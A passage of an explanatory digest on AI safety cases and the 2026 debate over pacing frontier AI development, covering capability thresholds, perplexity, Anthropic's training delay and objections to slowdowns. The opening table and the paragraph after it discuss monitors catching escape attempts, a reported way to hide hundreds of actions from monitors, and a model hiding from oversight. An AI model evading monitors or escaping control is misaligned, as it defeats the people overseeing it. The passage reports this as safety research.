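| Monitors would notice an attempt | Monitors caught staged attempts | METR and Redwood found a way to hide hundreds of actions |
| People could stop the run in time | Timed drills | OpenAI's procedure allows two periods of 30 minutes, which may be long for fast agents |
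| The model is not inclined to try | Regular tests during training | Anthropic's audits had not warned it of severe misalignment |

The claims can still support one another, since a monitor may catch a model that escapes. But the combined argument is much weaker if one fault can defeat several safeguards. For example, if a capable model hides from monitors, people also have a harder time stopping the run, and the records of its behavior are weaker evidence of its intentions.

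On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed a related idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, and the first threshold would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. Altman and Brockman also want evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, because even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it.

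They suggest perplexity as the main measure of capability, alongside other tests. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the model's average loss per token in nats. A loss of 2 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 7.4 equally likely tokens. A loss of 1.9 gives about 6.7.

Unlike a count of operations, perplexity reflects improvements in algorithms and data. But two laboratories can get different values for equally good models if they use different test texts or divide text into tokens differently. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that comparing laboratories is difficult. Perplexity may also miss much of what later reinforcement learning adds, such as skill at breaking into computers, because it measures how well a model predicts text.

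### The dispute over pacing

In August 2026, some senior leaders and many employees of AI companies signed a letter calling for ways to "pace" the frontier. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets this as controlling when developers in a given country, or worldwide, build AI above a specified level of capability. The group thinks it may be good to start with American regulation, without waiting for an international agreement. *Coordinated Pausing* earlier examined how developers could pause together if one of them found dangerous abilities in a model.

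Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, publicized the idea much more widely in September with his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed it. On 30 November Amodei published a second part, announcing that Anthropic had delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to improve alignment and security. According to Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026), he called the delay preventive and said it could be extended, while smaller-scale research continued.

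Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei suggested that a law could begin with a 60- to 90-day wait. He worries that AI systems will soon help build their successors faster than people can check the results.

Amodei's preferred trigger for regulation seems to have changed during the year. The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes his June proposal for mandatory outside testing of models above a compute threshold. UA.News reports that in November he preferred to restrict models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards, and named no amount of compute. An authority would set the exact levels.

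Opponents of a slowdown argue that AI may speed up research on diseases and help defenders find security flaws, and that a delay would postpone these benefits even if it made models safer. Amodei partly agrees. He considers a general pause undesirable, and infeasible because authoritarian states might overtake the countries that stopped. Chris Selland, a lecturer in entrepreneurship, doubts that a deliberate slowdown is needed. He told PYMNTS in *Experts Say Potential Frontier AI Slowdown Won’t Slow Adoption* that companies have an economic reason to advance only as fast as the market can absorb new models, and that talk of AI improving itself is often exaggerated.

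Competition is the most persuasive objection to a pause by one company. According to a report summarized by Fudan University, that company would fall behind without making the field safer, so the leading laboratories in several countries would have to stop together and verify that the others had stopped. Altman and Brockman make a similar complaint about their own September pause, saying it put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage when the company did not know what standards its rivals followed.

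The objection applies less clearly to a rule for all American companies. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held back new models for longer, Chinese developers would have less to copy. If American companies gave up some of their compute, they would lose ground, but proportionally less than the compute they gave up. For example, if each step in capability takes ten times as much compute, a company that gives up half its compute loses about 0.3 of a step. These estimates depend on how much of their progress Chinese companies owe to imitation. Delaying releases alone would not slow research inside the American laboratories.

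Critics also question the companies' motives. Maya Mikhailov, who runs the AI company Savvi AI, told PYMNTS that most business customers don't use the newest models, so a laboratory can save billions of dollars by training fewer new models and selling the ones it has. Regulation might also burden its cheaper competitors. In 2025, David Sacks, a former White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to shape rules in its favor. The economist Alex Tabarrok replied that companies usually win this kind of influence slowly and out of public view, whereas the argument over AI is loud and public. Opponents of a slowdown may have financial motives too. Jensen Huang, who opposes one, heads Nvidia, which sells the chips used for training.

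A voluntary agreement between competitors might also break antitrust law. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A law imposing the same limits on every company would avoid this problem, but President Trump has been skeptical of calls to slow down.

Outsiders also cannot easily check a pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and that only Anthropic will decide when it is ready to continue. Anthropic had told prospective investors in October that it had delayed a run by more than a month, and it kept releasing models through the autumn. The writer believes the company did move something, since a false statement to investors would be legally risky, but sees no way to audit the dates.

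In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz says Anthropic is doing too little. Amodei promises that the company will stop if it can no longer build AI safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how it would know when it had reached that point. He welcomes Anthropic and OpenAI's commitment to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with employee-like access. But he says the companies have given evaluators less access than they promised, partly to protect their trade secrets.
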